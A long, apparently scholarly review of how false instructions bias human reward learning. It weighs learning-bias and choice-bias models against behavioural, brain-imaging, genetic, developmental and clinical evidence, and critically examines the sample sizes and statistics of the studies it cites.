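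The learning-bias model was also at a disadvantage in training because it started every symbol at 0.5 and could not favour the praised symbol until it had outcomes to distort. Someone who believes the instruction should favour that symbol from the first trial, as the fixed choice bias predicts. The learning-bias model might have done better with a higher starting value for the praised symbol, like the one in Biele and colleagues' combined model.

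A fixed bonus should shift people's choices by about the same amount, in log odds, throughout training, and the course of learning fits this reasonably well. Tardiff and colleagues compared the praised pair with the equally difficult unpraised pair, and the gap between them did not change significantly from block to block. But each block had 20 trials with each pair, so a learning bias that built up within the first dozen choices might look much the same.

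The disagreement at test is harder to dismiss, because both research groups used that phase to measure learning. Without feedback, people can't adjust to the latest outcome or try out a guess, so many researchers treated test choices as a fairly pure measure of the values in the striatum. To fit a model to the test phase, they run its learning rule through the outcomes each person saw in training, then check how well the final values predict that person's test choices.

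People still have to choose at test, however, so an instruction that biases choice can affect their test choices too. Either account can explain why people strongly prefer the praised symbol to an equally poor one. The instruction may have inflated the value they learned for that symbol, or they may have learned equal values for both and added a bonus to the praised one when choosing. Tardiff and colleagues cite several studies that question whether the test phase measures learning alone. In one, from 2014, Collins and Frank reanalysed test choices with a different model, and an apparent learning bias linked to a striatal gene then looked like a choice bias.

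Both biases could also operate in the same person. In the example, a learning bias with a factor of 2 and a choice bonus of 0.16 would together give the praised option an effective value of 0.79, the same as a learning bias with a factor of 3 and no choice bonus. Tardiff and colleagues expect the two biases to be hard to distinguish with a model that includes both, and they call for new experiments, not just better models. One such experiment would be to tell people after training that the instruction was false, then test them without giving them a chance to learn anything new.

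### Can an instruction start a bias that feeds itself?

Both accounts assume that the instruction keeps influencing people, either at each outcome or at each choice. But if people are biased towards whatever they have chosen, the instruction might only need to influence them at the beginning.

Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, found a confirmation bias in people who had not been told which option was better. In the first experiment, 20 people chose between two options and saw only the result of their choice. They learned more from results that were better than expected than from results that were worse. Optimism could explain this, so in a second experiment, another 20 people also saw what the option they turned down would have paid. They learned more about that option when it did worse than expected, which suggests that people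 gave more weight to results that supported their choice.

A model with one learning rate for confirming results and another for contradicting ones fit the data from the second experiment best. It fit better than a model with four separate learning rates or one with a general preference for good news. In one condition both options won half the time, yet the participants with the strongest bias still tended to settle on one option more than other participants did.

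People who tend to repeat their last choice can look as if they have a confirmation bias, because they too stay with an option after it loses. Palminteri and colleagues fitted a model of such repetition, and it did worse than the confirmation model. But when the number of choices per person is limited, as it is in many such experiments, a fitted model can show one tendency when the other produced the choices, so part of the apparent bias may be repetition.

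A confirmation bias may usually be helpful. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, show with simulations that it can increase the rewards a learner earns. It can do this by widening the gap between the learned values of the options. In the worked example, suppose a learner sees the results of both options, nearly always chooses the better one, and doubles the learning rate for results that support its choice and halves it for results that don't. The values settle near 0.90 and 0.10 instead of 0.70 and 0.30. With a temperature of 0.2, this raises the share of good choices from 88% to 98%.

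If a false instruction leads the learner to start with the worse option and the learner keeps choosing it, then under the same rule its value settles near 0.63 and the better option's value near 0.37. The learner now ranks the two options in the wrong order, and every choice based on that ranking strengthens the mistake, even if the learner has forgotten the instruction by then.

This depends on people knowing what the outcome of the other option would have been. If they learn only about the option they choose, the learned value of the worse option still rises to 0.63, but that of the better one rises to about 0.90 once they have tried it often enough. Tardiff and colleagues' participants chose the better symbol in the praised pair about 35 times each, which should have been enough. But the task told people whether each choice was "correct", and someone told that one of two symbols was incorrect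 may well assume that the other was correct, and so learn about both.

A self-reinforcing bias could then explain why people preferred the praised symbol to another that had won equally often. Most people had come to avoid that other symbol in its own pair, so its value would have fallen to around 0.10. The training results are harder to explain this way, because people on average moved slowly away from the praised symbol, whereas such a bias should have strengthened their preference for it.

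The average could combine two distinct groups, though. A learner who happens to switch to the better symbol for a while should come to prefer that one instead. By the last block, some people would then choose the praised symbol nearly every time and others hardly ever, with few in between. If the praised symbol gets a fixed bonus of similar size in everyone, most people should choose it about half the time.

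## How does the brain combine an instruction with reward feedback?

The prefrontal cortex appears to hold the instruction and change how the brain's reward areas respond to feedback. Researchers disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex also changes what those areas learn. This is hard to tell from people's choices, but brain activity may help because it can reflect how much people expect from an option and how much a result surprises them.

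Most of the studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures oxygen in the blood. Active brain cells draw in more oxygenated blood, so the scans show where activity has risen, with a delay of a few seconds. Researchers fit a model to each person's behaviour and use it to calculate the learned value and prediction error on every trial. They then look for brain areas whose activity rises and falls with these quantities.

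### What each account predicts

If an instruction distorts learning, the brain may respond less to losses from the praised option only early on. For example, suppose a learning-bias learner has a base learning rate of 0.1 and a factor of 2, and the praised option wins 30% of the time, as in the earlier example. From a starting value of 0.5, a loss lowers this learner's value by 0.025, half the usual amount. As the value climbs towards 0.63, losses become more surprising. A loss then lowers it by 0.63 × 0.05, or about 0.03, the same as for an unbiased learner whose value has settled at 0.30.

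After long experience, the models predict these values and prediction errors for the praised option:

| Model | Learned value | Prediction error after a win | Prediction error after a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bias, or fixed choice bias | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Learning bias, factor of 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 | −0.63 |
| Outcome bonus of 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

The outcome bonus leaves the prediction errors unchanged because the learner comes to expect it. Activity in an area that signals prediction errors would look the same with or without the bonus. The learned values differ more, so activity at the moment of choice should be more informative. But a choice bias could still look like an inflated value if the area's activity reflects the learned value plus the bonus.

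### Weaker responses to feedback

In *How instructed knowledge modulates the neural systems of reward learning*, Li, Delgado and Phelps (2011) scanned people who were choosing between cues that paid money with different probabilities. In one condition people had only feedback to learn from, and in the other the experimenters also told them the true odds. Knowing the odds improved people's choices. It also weakened their responses to feedback in the nucleus accumbens (the lower front part of the striatum), around the hippocampus and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a lower middle area where activity usually rises with reward. The weakening correlated with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an upper outer area that helps people keep rules in mind.

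Responses to feedback would weaken somewhat in any learner who started with the right expectations. If a cue is rewarded 80% of the time, someone who starts with a value of 0.5 has a first prediction error of size 0.5 whether they win or lose. Someone who knows the odds has an error of 0.2 after a win and 0.8 after a loss, for an average of 0.32. Li and colleagues also propose that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex turns down responses to feedback when people have little use for it. The correlation alone can't show that the prefrontal cortex causes the weakening.

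Expectations can also make some responses stronger. Fouragnan and colleagues (2013), in *Reputational priors magnify striatal responses to violations of trust*, scanned 20 people who repeatedly decided whether to trust a partner with money. When people had information about the partners' reputations, activity in the striatum followed the standard learning model less closely. But when a cooperative partner broke trust, activity in the caudate, a part of the striatum, fell further if people had this information than if they didn't. The table predicts this result for a learner with an inflated value, but someone who simply believed the reputation would also be more surprised.

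### Is following advice rewarding in itself?

Biele and colleagues looked for signs of an outcome bonus in the brains of their 21 card players. They searched the reward areas for places that were more active after results from the recommended deck than after those from the other decks. To count as a reward signal, the activity also had to be higher after gains than after losses when players had not followed the advice.

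Only one cluster met both conditions. It covered part of the caudate and the septal area, a small region near the middle of the brain that earlier studies had linked to reward and trust. Gains from the recommended deck raised activity there more than other gains did, and losses from that deck lowered it less than other losses did. Every deck produced gains and losses equally often, so the difference did not come from how often the decks paid. The analysis also controlled for the size of each gain and loss. The extra activity did not change detectably between the two halves of the experiment, which is consistent with a constant bonus.

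After people followed the advice, the ventral striatum (the lower part of the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens) and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded more weakly to both gains and losses. This resembles Li and colleagues' result. Biele and colleagues conclude that advice weakens the ordinary reward signal and adds a separate bonus, which makes following advice rewarding in itself.

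Biele and colleagues also report a finding that fits this conclusion less well. An outcome bonus raises the learned value of the recommended deck, so people should expect more reward when they choose it. Yet the study found no extra activity in the ventral striatum or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when people made that choice. Biele and colleagues use this result to argue against a rival explanation, that advice raises people's expectations, but the same objection applies to their own model. With only 21 people, though, they could easily have missed a real difference.

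The participants also decided for themselves when to follow the advice. Someone might leave the recommended deck after a run of losses and be in a different state of mind when the next result arrives. Biele and colleagues suggest that future experiments mix trials with and without advice at random.

### Warnings about electric shocks

Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016), in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, studied whether instructions could change what people had learned about a threat. They showed 68 people two images. One came with a mild electric shock about a third of the time, and the other never did. The images swapped roles three times. The experimenters told 30 of the participants about the initial odds and each swap, while the other 38 had to learn this from the shocks.

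People sweat slightly when they expect a shock, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. After each announcement, both images appeared at least twice before the newly dangerous one brought a shock. The informed group's skin responses had switched by then, so people did not need a shock to update their expectations.

Atlas and colleagues added one parameter, ρ, to the standard learning model. It measures how far the two images' learned values swap at the announcement, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete swap. The best estimate was 0.94 for the informed group and 0 for the uninformed group. When they fitted each person separately, the averages were 0.69 and 0.10, so the swap was less complete in some people. The uninformed group's learning rate was about 0.04, so an image that no longer brings shocks must appear about 16 times to lose half its learned value.

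In the uninformed group, activity in three brain areas followed the expectations people had learned from shocks: the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex (the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes) and the amygdala, which is important for learning about threats. In the informed group, activity in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex followed expectations that switched at the announcement, but activity in the amygdala followed expectations that changed only with experience. The changes in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex were correlated with prefrontal responses to the instructions. A person's brain could therefore hold an updated and an outdated expectation at the same time.

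The main analyses covered only the 20 people in each group whose skin responses had distinguished the two images before the first swap. Including everyone else led to the same conclusions. In their replies to reviewers, Atlas and colleagues acknowledge that the uninformed group adjusted slowly, probably because shocks were rare. They also note that they found no area that learns only from instructions. All three areas can learn from experience, and two also respond to instructions.

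These results count against a strict version of the choice-bias account, in which the striatum learns only from outcomes. But they don't show that instructions change how people weigh outcomes, because the striatum updated before any new shocks occurred. The task also involved no choices, and the instructions were true.

### When behaviour and brain waves disagree

Scalp electrodes track the timing of brain activity much more precisely than fMRI does, but they are less precise about its location. About a quarter of a second after feedback, they record a brief voltage change called the feedback-related negativity. It is usually more negative after a bad result than after a good one, and many researchers interpret it as a sign of a prediction error.

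Walsh and Anderson (2011), in *Modulation of the feedback-related negativity by instruction and experience*, recorded the feedback-related negativity, a brain response to feedback, while people learned which options were more likely to pay. When people also knew the true odds from the start, they immediately chose as well as they ever would. But their brain response still changed with experience, as it did when they had only feedback.

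Suppose an experimenter tells someone that an option pays 80% of the time. If the instruction sets the learned value to 0.8, then from the first trial a loss should be much more surprising than a win. If the instruction affects only choice, the learned value might start at 0.5, and wins and losses would be equally surprising until the person gained experience. The gradual change in the signal fits the second possibility. An instruction can therefore control what people do while at least one of the brain's learning signals still depends on experience.

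Atlas and colleagues' results for the striatum seem to conflict with Walsh and Anderson's. Both studies might be right, because the feedback-related negativity probably comes mostly from the middle of the frontal cortex, and expecting a shock may work differently from choosing a reward. Walsh and Anderson's study shows that a learning signal can persist when people receive a true instruction, but it doesn't show what happens to that signal when people follow a false one for hundreds of trials.

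### Dopamine genes

Some genes affect dopamine mainly in the prefrontal cortex and others mainly in the striatum, so researchers have used them to work out what each area contributes. The COMT gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine and has its largest effect in the prefrontal cortex. Each person has two copies of the gene, and each copy can be the Val or the Met version. The enzyme is about 40% less active in people with two Met copies than in people with two Val copies, so their prefrontal dopamine lasts longer. Earlier studies had linked the Met version to better working memory, which holds a small amount of information in mind for seconds.

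Doll and colleagues (2011) took saliva samples from more than 70 people who did the symbol task with false statements. During training, people with at least one Met copy of the COMT gene followed the false statement more persistently. Two genes that affect how cells in the striatum respond to dopamine, DARPP-32 and DRD2, predicted how far the instruction distorted learning. They also predicted how well people learned from good and bad results in general. According to Brown University, the DARPP-32 variant that helped people learn faster without advice also made them more easily misled by it.

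However, dopamine in the striatum can also affect how people turn values into choices, so a link with a striatal gene doesn't prove that the instruction acts on learning.

Tardiff and colleagues only partly replicated the COMT result. When they compared people with at least one Met copy to people with none, as Doll and colleagues had, they found no difference during training. A difference appeared when they separated out the 15 people with two Met copies. This group's odds of choosing the better symbol in the praised pair were about 60% lower than those of the other groups, roughly the difference between choosing it 46% and 25% of the time. At test, people with more Met copies were more likely to choose the praised symbol over the equally poor one.

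Tardiff and colleagues also examined DAT1, a gene for the protein that clears dopamine from the striatum. Its versions differ in how many times a stretch of DNA repeats, usually nine or ten. In training, the 35 people with a nine-repeat copy did somewhat worse on the praised pair than the other 67. The researchers then combined the two genes into a score from 0 to 3. Only the seven people with the top score, who had two Met copies of COMT and a nine-repeat copy of DAT1, differed from the rest in training. Their odds of choosing the better symbol were about one-seventh of the others' odds, and they showed no sign of improving. At test, all seven chose the praised symbol over the equally poor one every time.

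Seven people are too few to support a general claim. The COMT and DAT1 effects in training both come largely from these seven people, so they aren't independent findings. Tardiff and colleagues report that a group this extreme would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but they decided to combine the genes after seeing the separate results. When they combined the genes using Doll and colleagues' grouping for COMT, the effect disappeared.

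The biological explanation is also uncertain. Tardiff and colleagues assume that the nine-repeat version increases the protein that clears dopamine, lowering dopamine levels in the striatum. They cite a review of brain scans that supports this in healthy people, but other studies found the opposite or no effect.

*The Role of Dopaminergic Genes in Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* provides another test of these genes, using the symbol task. Among 95 healthy people who completed it, those with ten-repeat versions of DAT1 performed better than those with a nine-repeat copy. This does not clearly support Tardiff and colleagues' findings, because they found no effect of DAT1 on pairs without a false statement. The study also covered ten variants in five genes. If none affected performance, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false positive about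 40% of the time, unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Candidate-gene studies, which test a few hand-picked genes, have a poor record. Border and colleagues (2019) tested 18 much-studied genes for depression in samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people and found them no more closely associated with depression than other genes. Small studies can reliably detect only large effects. With two groups of 35 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which would mean that the gene explained about 10% of the variation between people. Single common variants rarely explain even 1% of the variation in behaviour. An effect may be larger in a narrow laboratory task than in an illness, but the gene results are weak evidence until much larger studies replicate them.

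Even if these genetic findings hold up, they may not extend to beliefs that people care about. Brown University's article mentions politics as an area where people show confirmation bias. But as its title states, the dissertation *Dopaminergic Genes Predictive of Unmotivated Confirmation Bias* found that these genes do not predict motivated confirmation bias, which often arises when a belief is part of someone's identity.

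### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

Genes and scans can only show correlations, so Tardiff and colleagues tried to change prefrontal activity directly. They passed a weak electric current between an electrode over the left prefrontal cortex and another above the right eye. The current ran for 20 minutes, starting three minutes before training. One group received it in the direction the researchers expected to strengthen prefrontal control, a second received it in the opposite direction, and a third received a sham treatment that stopped after 30 seconds. After exclusions, each group had between 33 and 36 people.

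The researchers expected the strengthening current to make people follow the false statement more. Between the first and second training blocks, the sham group moved away from the statement, and their odds of choosing the better symbol rose by 88% relative to the unpraised pair. People who received the strengthening current did not improve. This difference appeared only early in training. The opposite current had no detectable effect, and neither current affected choices at test.

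This is thin evidence that the prefrontal cortex causes the bias. The main analysis had 16 terms testing for an effect of stimulation, and only one passed the 5% threshold (p = 0.03). We would expect about one such result by chance if stimulation did nothing. The result was in the predicted direction, which makes it more believable, but it was no longer significant in an analysis of the praised pair alone. Stimulation also had no detectable effect on the bias parameter of the best model, and the current may have spread to other brain areas.

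The lack of an effect at test does not clearly favour the choice-bias account, because either account could predict an effect there. A distorted value should have lasted until the test. A current that strengthened a choice bias could also have affected test choices, because the after-effects of stimulation can last up to an hour and the test came soon after training.

### From an instruction to a practised action

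According to *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing*, people store verbal instructions in the back of the hippocampus. *Assembling Old Tricks for New Tasks* (Huang, Hazy, Herd and O'Reilly, 2013) presents a neural network model of how the brain might turn a stored instruction into an action, and how practice might make that action automatic.

The model has a fast pathway through the hippocampus and a slow one through the parietal cortex, towards the upper back of the brain. If someone hears "press left when you see a star", the hippocampus stores the link between the star and the left press in one go. When a star appears, the hippocampus retrieves the link. The basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum, then let the link into the prefrontal cortex, which pushes the movement areas towards a left press. This push can override an old habit of pressing right.

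The slow pathway directly connects what people see to what they do. With practice, the connection between the star and the left press grows stronger, until they can respond without retrieving the instruction.

In this model, an instruction first biases choice, and practice then turns it into a learned response. People learn the response itself rather than how much reward it brings, so someone who followed a false instruction for long enough might keep following it without overvaluing the option or remembering the instruction. Neither the learning-bias nor the choice-bias account includes this possibility. The model explains how people carry out instructions, but Huang and colleagues did not design it to predict what happens when rewards contradict those instructions.

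As participants in Fregni and colleagues' study practised instructed rules, activity in parts of the basal ganglia, including the caudate and nucleus accumbens, rose more than it did when people learned by trial and error or by watching someone else. Activity also rose more in the default mode network, a set of areas that are often more active when people aren't concentrating on a task. This second increase would make sense if instructed actions needed less attention with practice, as the model predicts.

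The increase in the nucleus accumbens is harder to interpret, because researchers associate that area more with reward than with choosing movements. Rising activity in these areas also doesn't show that control passed from the hippocampus to the parietal cortex. A more direct test would examine whether activity in the hippocampus predicts correct responses early in practice and activity in the parietal cortex predicts them later.

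### Learning bias or choice bias?

The best brain evidence for learning bias is the extra response to results in Biele and colleagues' study, because a bonus that acted only on choice would not be expected to appear after the result. The links with DARPP-32 and DRD2 also support learning bias but are less reliable. The best evidence for choice bias is Walsh and Anderson's brain-wave study. The seven extreme participants in Tardiff and colleagues' study weakly support choice bias too, because they were already following the false statement unusually closely in the first block, before a learning bias had much time to build up. However, a high starting value or a very strong learning bias could have produced the same behaviour.

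Weaker responses to feedback and the link with COMT fit both accounts. A person who holds an instruction firmly in mind could use it to reinterpret each result or to overrule what they have learned from earlier results. The brain evidence doesn't clearly favour either account, and different brain areas may well process the same instruction differently.

Atlas and colleagues' findings also complicate the proposed experiment in which researchers tell people after training that the instruction was false. If words can change values in the striatum immediately, this correction might repair a distorted value before the test begins. Researchers could avoid this problem by scanning people at the end of training, before the correction, to see whether the striatum responds more to the praised symbol than to an equally poor one.

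## Who sticks to a wrong instruction longest, and what makes people drop it?

Adults are more biased by a false instruction than adolescents, and probably more than children. People also hold on to bad advice longer if the first results agree with it. Two studies of people with schizophrenia found conflicting evidence on whether the disorder makes people less susceptible to false instructions.

### Children and adolescents

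Researchers in New York turned the symbol task into a game about helping a hungry mouse find cheese behind one of two coloured mouseholes. The players were 30 children aged 6 to 12, 31 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 26 adults aged 18 to 34. In one pair, mousehole A had cheese 80% of the time and B 20%. In the other two pairs, C and E had it 70% of the time and D and F 30%. Everyone saw a false hint that F had "a good chance of containing cheese". Players saw each pair 60 times in training, then took the usual test without feedback.

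All three age groups followed the hint at first and gradually moved away from it, adolescents fastest. The groups differed most clearly in the test. When D and F appeared together, adults chose F 81% of the time, close to the 83% that Tardiff and colleagues found. Children chose it 61% of the time and adolescents 54%, neither significantly different from chance. Adults differed from children by about 0.7 standard deviations and from adolescents by about 0.9. Still, age explained only about 6% of the variation between people on a broader measure of bias.

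The researchers think the difference arises because the prefrontal cortex's connections with the striatum keep changing into adulthood, even though the striatum responds to rewards from childhood. If instructions distort learning in the striatum through the prefrontal cortex, they should do so less in younger people. In line with this, the learning-bias model described adults' test choices better than the standard model did, while the standard model was better for both younger groups.

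However, the experiment included no brain scans, and the researchers did not fit a choice-bias model. Younger players may have learned F's value more accurately, or they may have given the hint less weight when choosing. Late prefrontal development could explain either possibility.

Perhaps children and adolescents understand, trust or remember an instruction less than adults do. Misunderstanding is unlikely, because players had to identify the recommended mousehole in a quiz before the game, and all age groups favoured it at first. But some younger players may have forgotten the hint during the 180 training trials. Asking all players afterwards which mousehole the hint had recommended would help to check this.

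Trust could also explain the age difference, since the false hint came from nobody in particular and adolescents might give up on such a hint sooner than adults do. A teacher can strongly influence children. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* (Pereg, Hertz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues in which children explored a toy less after a seemingly knowledgeable teacher had explained how to use it. The age difference might therefore shrink or disappear if a teacher gave the false hint.

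Younger players also chose more randomly, which makes any preference look weaker. On test pairs drawn from A, B, C and D, adults chose the better mousehole about 78% of the time, adolescents 66% and children 61%. If all three groups liked F equally and differed only in randomness, scaling down the adults' preference for F over D (in log odds) in proportion to each group's performance on those pairs predicts that adolescents would choose F 69% of the time and children 62%. Children actually chose F 61% of the time, almost exactly as predicted. Adolescents chose it 54% of the time, well below the prediction (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 65%). This rough calculation suggests that the adolescents provide better evidence of a real age difference than the children.

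### People with schizophrenia

Researchers can also test the prefrontal explanation by studying people with schizophrenia, a disorder that can cause hallucinations and delusions. Schizophrenia has been linked to poor communication between brain areas, including the prefrontal cortex and the striatum. If the prefrontal cortex has less influence on the striatum in people with schizophrenia, a false instruction should bias them less than it biases other people.

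*Reduced susceptibility to confirmation bias in schizophrenia* (Doll, Waltz and colleagues, 2014) compared 48 patients with schizophrenia to 38 people without it. After training, both groups overvalued a symbol that the experimenters had falsely praised, but the patients overvalued it less. The patients also learned less well about symbols the experimenters had said nothing about, especially in the most predictable pairs.

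As with the children, poor learning or random choice could make a bias look smaller. To check whether the striatum was impaired, Doll and colleagues used a second task meant to depend on it more directly, and found no difference between the groups. Among participants who had learned in both tasks, the groups still differed more in the task with the false instruction. This makes a general learning problem less likely, though it doesn't show directly that the prefrontal cortex was responsible.

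A larger study, *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, compared 102 patients with 120 people without the disorder. It followed how participants gave up the false belief during training, which lasted at most 160 trials. The falsely praised symbol won 30% of the time and its partner 80%, and another pair had the same odds but no false statement. The table shows how often each group chose the better symbol in its first ten trials with each pair, and how much that changed by the last ten:

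| Group | Ordinary pair, first ten | Change by last ten | Praised pair, first ten | Change by last ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 58% | +9 points | 43% | +10 points |
| Controls | 69% | +1 point | 48% | +13 points |

The false statement initially lowered accuracy by 15 points in patients and 21 points in controls, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that controls then overcame the false belief faster, but their evidence for this is weak. Controls did better on the praised pair overall (p = 0.018), but their rate of improvement did not differ significantly from the patients' (p = 0.426). They improved by only three points more than patients, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

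The groups did differ in another analysis, which compared improvement on the two pairs (p = 0.045), but the difference came mostly from the ordinary pair. The controls already chose the better symbol 69% of the time in their first ten trials with that pair and barely improved afterwards, while the patients started lower and partly caught up.

The 2022 study did not reproduce the main result from 2014. At test, neither group showed a significant bias towards the praised symbol. Since even the controls showed no clear bias, the study is a poor test of whether patients are less biased. The researchers suggest that the Japanese characters they used as symbols were hard to name and remember, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Tardiff and colleagues also used Japanese characters and found a strong bias at test.

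Both schizophrenia studies found that the false statement affected patients, but only the smaller one found that it affected them less. Medication could also have influenced the results, because antipsychotic drugs act on dopamine and most of the patients in the larger study were in hospital.

People with a disorder known for fixed false beliefs could still be less attached to a false instruction. A delusion is the patient's own conviction, usually about something that matters a great deal to them, whereas the false instruction is someone else's claim about a meaningless symbol. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that patients whose beliefs are less flexible tend to have more severe delusions, but this finding only compares patients with one another.

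### When bad advice starts well

Staudinger and Büchel (2013), in *How initial confirmatory experience potentiates the detrimental influence of bad advice*, found that people held on to bad advice longer when their first few results supported it. They told participants that two symbols were likely to win, although both usually lost, and arranged the early feedback so that one symbol started with wins and the other with losses. Participants were slow to learn to avoid both symbols, and later offered too much money for them in an auction. Both effects were stronger for the symbol that had started with wins.

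The standard learning model doesn't predict this, because early results soon lose their influence on the learned value. Adding a constant learning bias or choice bonus doesn't help, because the learner still ends up with the same long-run preference whether the first results were wins or losses. A constant choice bonus should also have raised people's bids for both recommended symbols equally. Perhaps people trust advice more after it succeeds, and then blame later losses on bad luck.

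Staudinger and Büchel also scanned participants' brains, including the ventral pallidum, an area that receives signals from the lower striatum. People whose ventral pallidum responded more strongly to early wins later offered more for the symbols, while responses to later wins did not predict their offers. This fits the idea that early wins have a special effect, but the finding is a correlation, so activity in this area may not have caused people to overvalue the symbols.

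Early wins also improve a symbol's overall record, so people might value it more even without the advice. Pilditch and Custers (2018), in *Communicated beliefs about action-outcomes*, avoided this problem in a series of online experiments. Participants chose between two options for money after hearing a favourable claim about one of them. The odds reversed halfway through, so the two options were equally profitable overall. The early results supported the claim for some participants and undermined it for others.

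People's first choices followed the claim in both cases. After that, the claim biased their choices only if the early results had supported it. Pilditch and Custers repeated this finding with different odds and numbers of trials. Participants saw the outcomes of both options on every trial, so a failure to try the alternative can't explain why the bias lasted. A confirmation bias towards whatever they had chosen could explain it, because people who saw the claim succeed early would have followed it more often.

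These results suggest that a simple way to make people drop bad advice is to show them early on that it fails. They are hard to reconcile with Tardiff and colleagues' experiment, where a false statement had a strong effect after 240 trials even though the praised symbol lost more often than it won from the beginning. Luck may explain part of this discrepancy. Someone who tries a symbol that wins 30% of the time has a 66% chance of at least one win in the first three tries, so many participants would have had some early support for the false statement. Researchers could check whether those people clung to it longest. The incentives also differed, since Pilditch and Custers' participants were playing for money while Tardiff and colleagues paid everyone the same.

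### Repeated advice from one adviser

People who receive advice repeatedly can track how often the adviser is right, whereas a single instruction gives them little chance to judge who gave it. Pereg and colleagues used repeated advice to separate trust in a particular adviser from a general readiness to follow advice.

The analysis covered 140 of the 153 people who completed both online sessions. On each trial, participants chose between two of four cards, each of which paid $1 or nothing with odds that changed slowly. A cartoon teacher picked the better card 63% of the time on average. The computer generated the teacher's pick on every trial but showed it on only 60% of them. Comparing trials with and without visible advice therefore showed how often people agreed with the teacher because of the advice and how often they would have agreed anyway.

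People picked the teacher's card 66% of the time when they saw the advice and 48% when they didn't. Participants did the task on two consecutive days, and each person's difference between the two conditions correlated at 0.73 across days, so some people are consistently more inclined to follow advice than others.

Following the advice was often reasonable. The experimenters had told participants that the teachers knew the game, and someone who always followed a teacher would have picked the better card 63% of the time. The 48% agreement on trials without advice is about chance level, which suggests that people's own experience gave them little useful information.

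The model that best predicted people's choices combined their experience of the cards, their experience of the teacher and a fixed bonus for following advice:

value of the advised card = ω × Q_card + (1 − ω) × Q_follow + φ

Q_card is the learned value of the card, and Q_follow is the learned value of following this teacher, which rises when following the advice leads to reward and falls when it doesn't. The weight ω (about 0.7) sets how much people rely on the card's record instead of the teacher's. The bonus φ (about 0.2) stays the same however often the teacher is wrong. Because of this bonus, someone who has found following and rejecting a teacher's advice equally rewarding would still favour the recommended card unless its learned value was at least 0.29 below the other card's (0.2 divided by 0.7).

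Pereg and colleagues looked for signs of trust and of a general readiness to comply in people's behaviour as well. People were slightly more likely to keep following a teacher after doing so had been rewarded, which is a sign of learned trust. They also followed each new teacher before they had any experience of it, which is a sign of a general readiness to comply.

The researchers take this first response as evidence of a fixed readiness to comply, which bad results can't change. But people may instead start out trusting a new adviser and adjust from there, in which case bad results can wear down their trust. The first-encounter effect was about three times as large in the real data as in simulations with only the fixed bonus (0.64 compared with 0.20 in log odds), which suggests that some of the readiness to comply fades with experience. A model with high initial trust could test this.

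In another version of the experiment, people followed advice less when it came from a lottery wheel instead of a teacher. Participants knew all along that the teachers were computer characters, so even a cartoon face seems to make advice more persuasive.

### Wording, gains and losses

In *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames*, Chang (2025) tested whether people follow the same advice more readily when it is worded positively. In the first experiment, 38 university students made 100 choices between a green card and a blue card, whose odds changed from time to time. A correct choice earned a reward and a wrong one brought a loss. On each trial, a computerised adviser either told students to choose one card for a reward or warned them that choosing the other would bring a loss. Because there were only two cards, both messages recommended the same choice.

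Students followed positively worded advice 78% of the time and negatively worded advice 70% of the time, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation (η² = 0.181). The adviser was right 60% of the time, so students would have done slightly better by always following the advice than they did with either positive wording (57% correct) or negative wording (54% correct).

In the second experiment, 19 students could only win rewards and 20 could only avoid losses. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 74 students, but its methods and statistics match 39.) Students playing for rewards followed positively worded advice 13.6 percentage points more often than negatively worded advice, while those trying to avoid losses followed both about equally. This interaction was fairly large (η² = 0.168), but its size is uncertain with so few students. Overall, students trying to avoid losses followed advice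 more than those playing for rewards.

Chang suggests that advice is more persuasive when its wording matches what people are trying to do, so warnings should work better when people face losses. A computational model of the students' choices gave slightly more weight to warnings in that group, but their actual choices showed no such preference. The model may also exaggerate how certain the difference between conditions is, because it estimates each person's settings partly from the group average, which makes people look more alike.

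The difficulty of understanding the sentences could also explain the results. A warning about one card makes people work out that they should choose the other, and some sentences also contained the word "not". For students playing for rewards, positive advice had neither complication, while negative advice ("you will not receive a reward") had both. For students avoiding losses, each kind of advice had one complication, because positive advice contained "not" and negative advice made them work out which card to choose. If each complication makes people a little less likely to follow advice, wording should matter for the first group and make little difference for the second, which is what happened. Chang acknowledges that using "not" is a problem and suggests replacing it with phrases such as "you will avoid loss".

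The experiments by Chang and by Pereg and colleagues used advice that was right more often than not, so they show what makes people follow imperfect advice, but not what makes them abandon advice that is usually wrong. People may find a clearly worded instruction from a human-looking source harder to give up, or they may just be more likely to follow it at the start.

### The cost of holding a rule in mind

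If the prefrontal explanation is right, adults follow bad instructions for longer because they can keep an instruction in mind and act on it despite a few disappointing results. This ability usually helps them, but it also makes them slow to give up a wrong instruction. The link Brown University reported between dopamine genes and sticking to advice would fit this explanation, but the genetic evidence is weak.

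The mousehole game shows both sides of this trade-off. At test, the false hint about F led adults to make worse choices when F appeared with A, which had cheese far more often. But the hint helped them when F appeared with B, the only mousehole that had cheese less often than F, because F was then the right choice. The hint did much less to hurt or help children and adolescents.

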